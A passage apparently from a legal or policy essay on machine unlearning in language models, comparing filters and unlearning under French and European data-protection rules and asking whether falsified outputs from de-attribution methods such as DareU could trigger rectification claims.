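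The French position fits somewhat awkwardly with the European one, because a filter hides the data but leaves it in the model, much as masking does in a database. The justification is that retraining may cost far more than the risk to the person warrants, whereas deleting a database record is cheap. On that reasoning, a developer could present unlearning as a kind of filter built into the weights, and the regulator would then ask how well it resists rewording, repeated questions and attacks. Unlike an ordinary filter, unlearning still works when someone downloads the weights, at least until they train the model further, but it has no rules for a regulator to inspect.

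Lu and colleagues warn that de-attribution, the approach DareU uses, "may not certify unlearning or data removal compliance". The approach also has a legal weakness. The CNIL's draft treats a model's statements about an identifiable person as personal data even if they are false. It exempts the provider when a statement is inferred from the user's prompt and doesn't come from the model's memory. It is unclear whether this exemption covers a birth date that a model invents because its developer trained it away from the true one. If it doesn't, a person who has had a correct date removed could ask the developer to rectify the false one.
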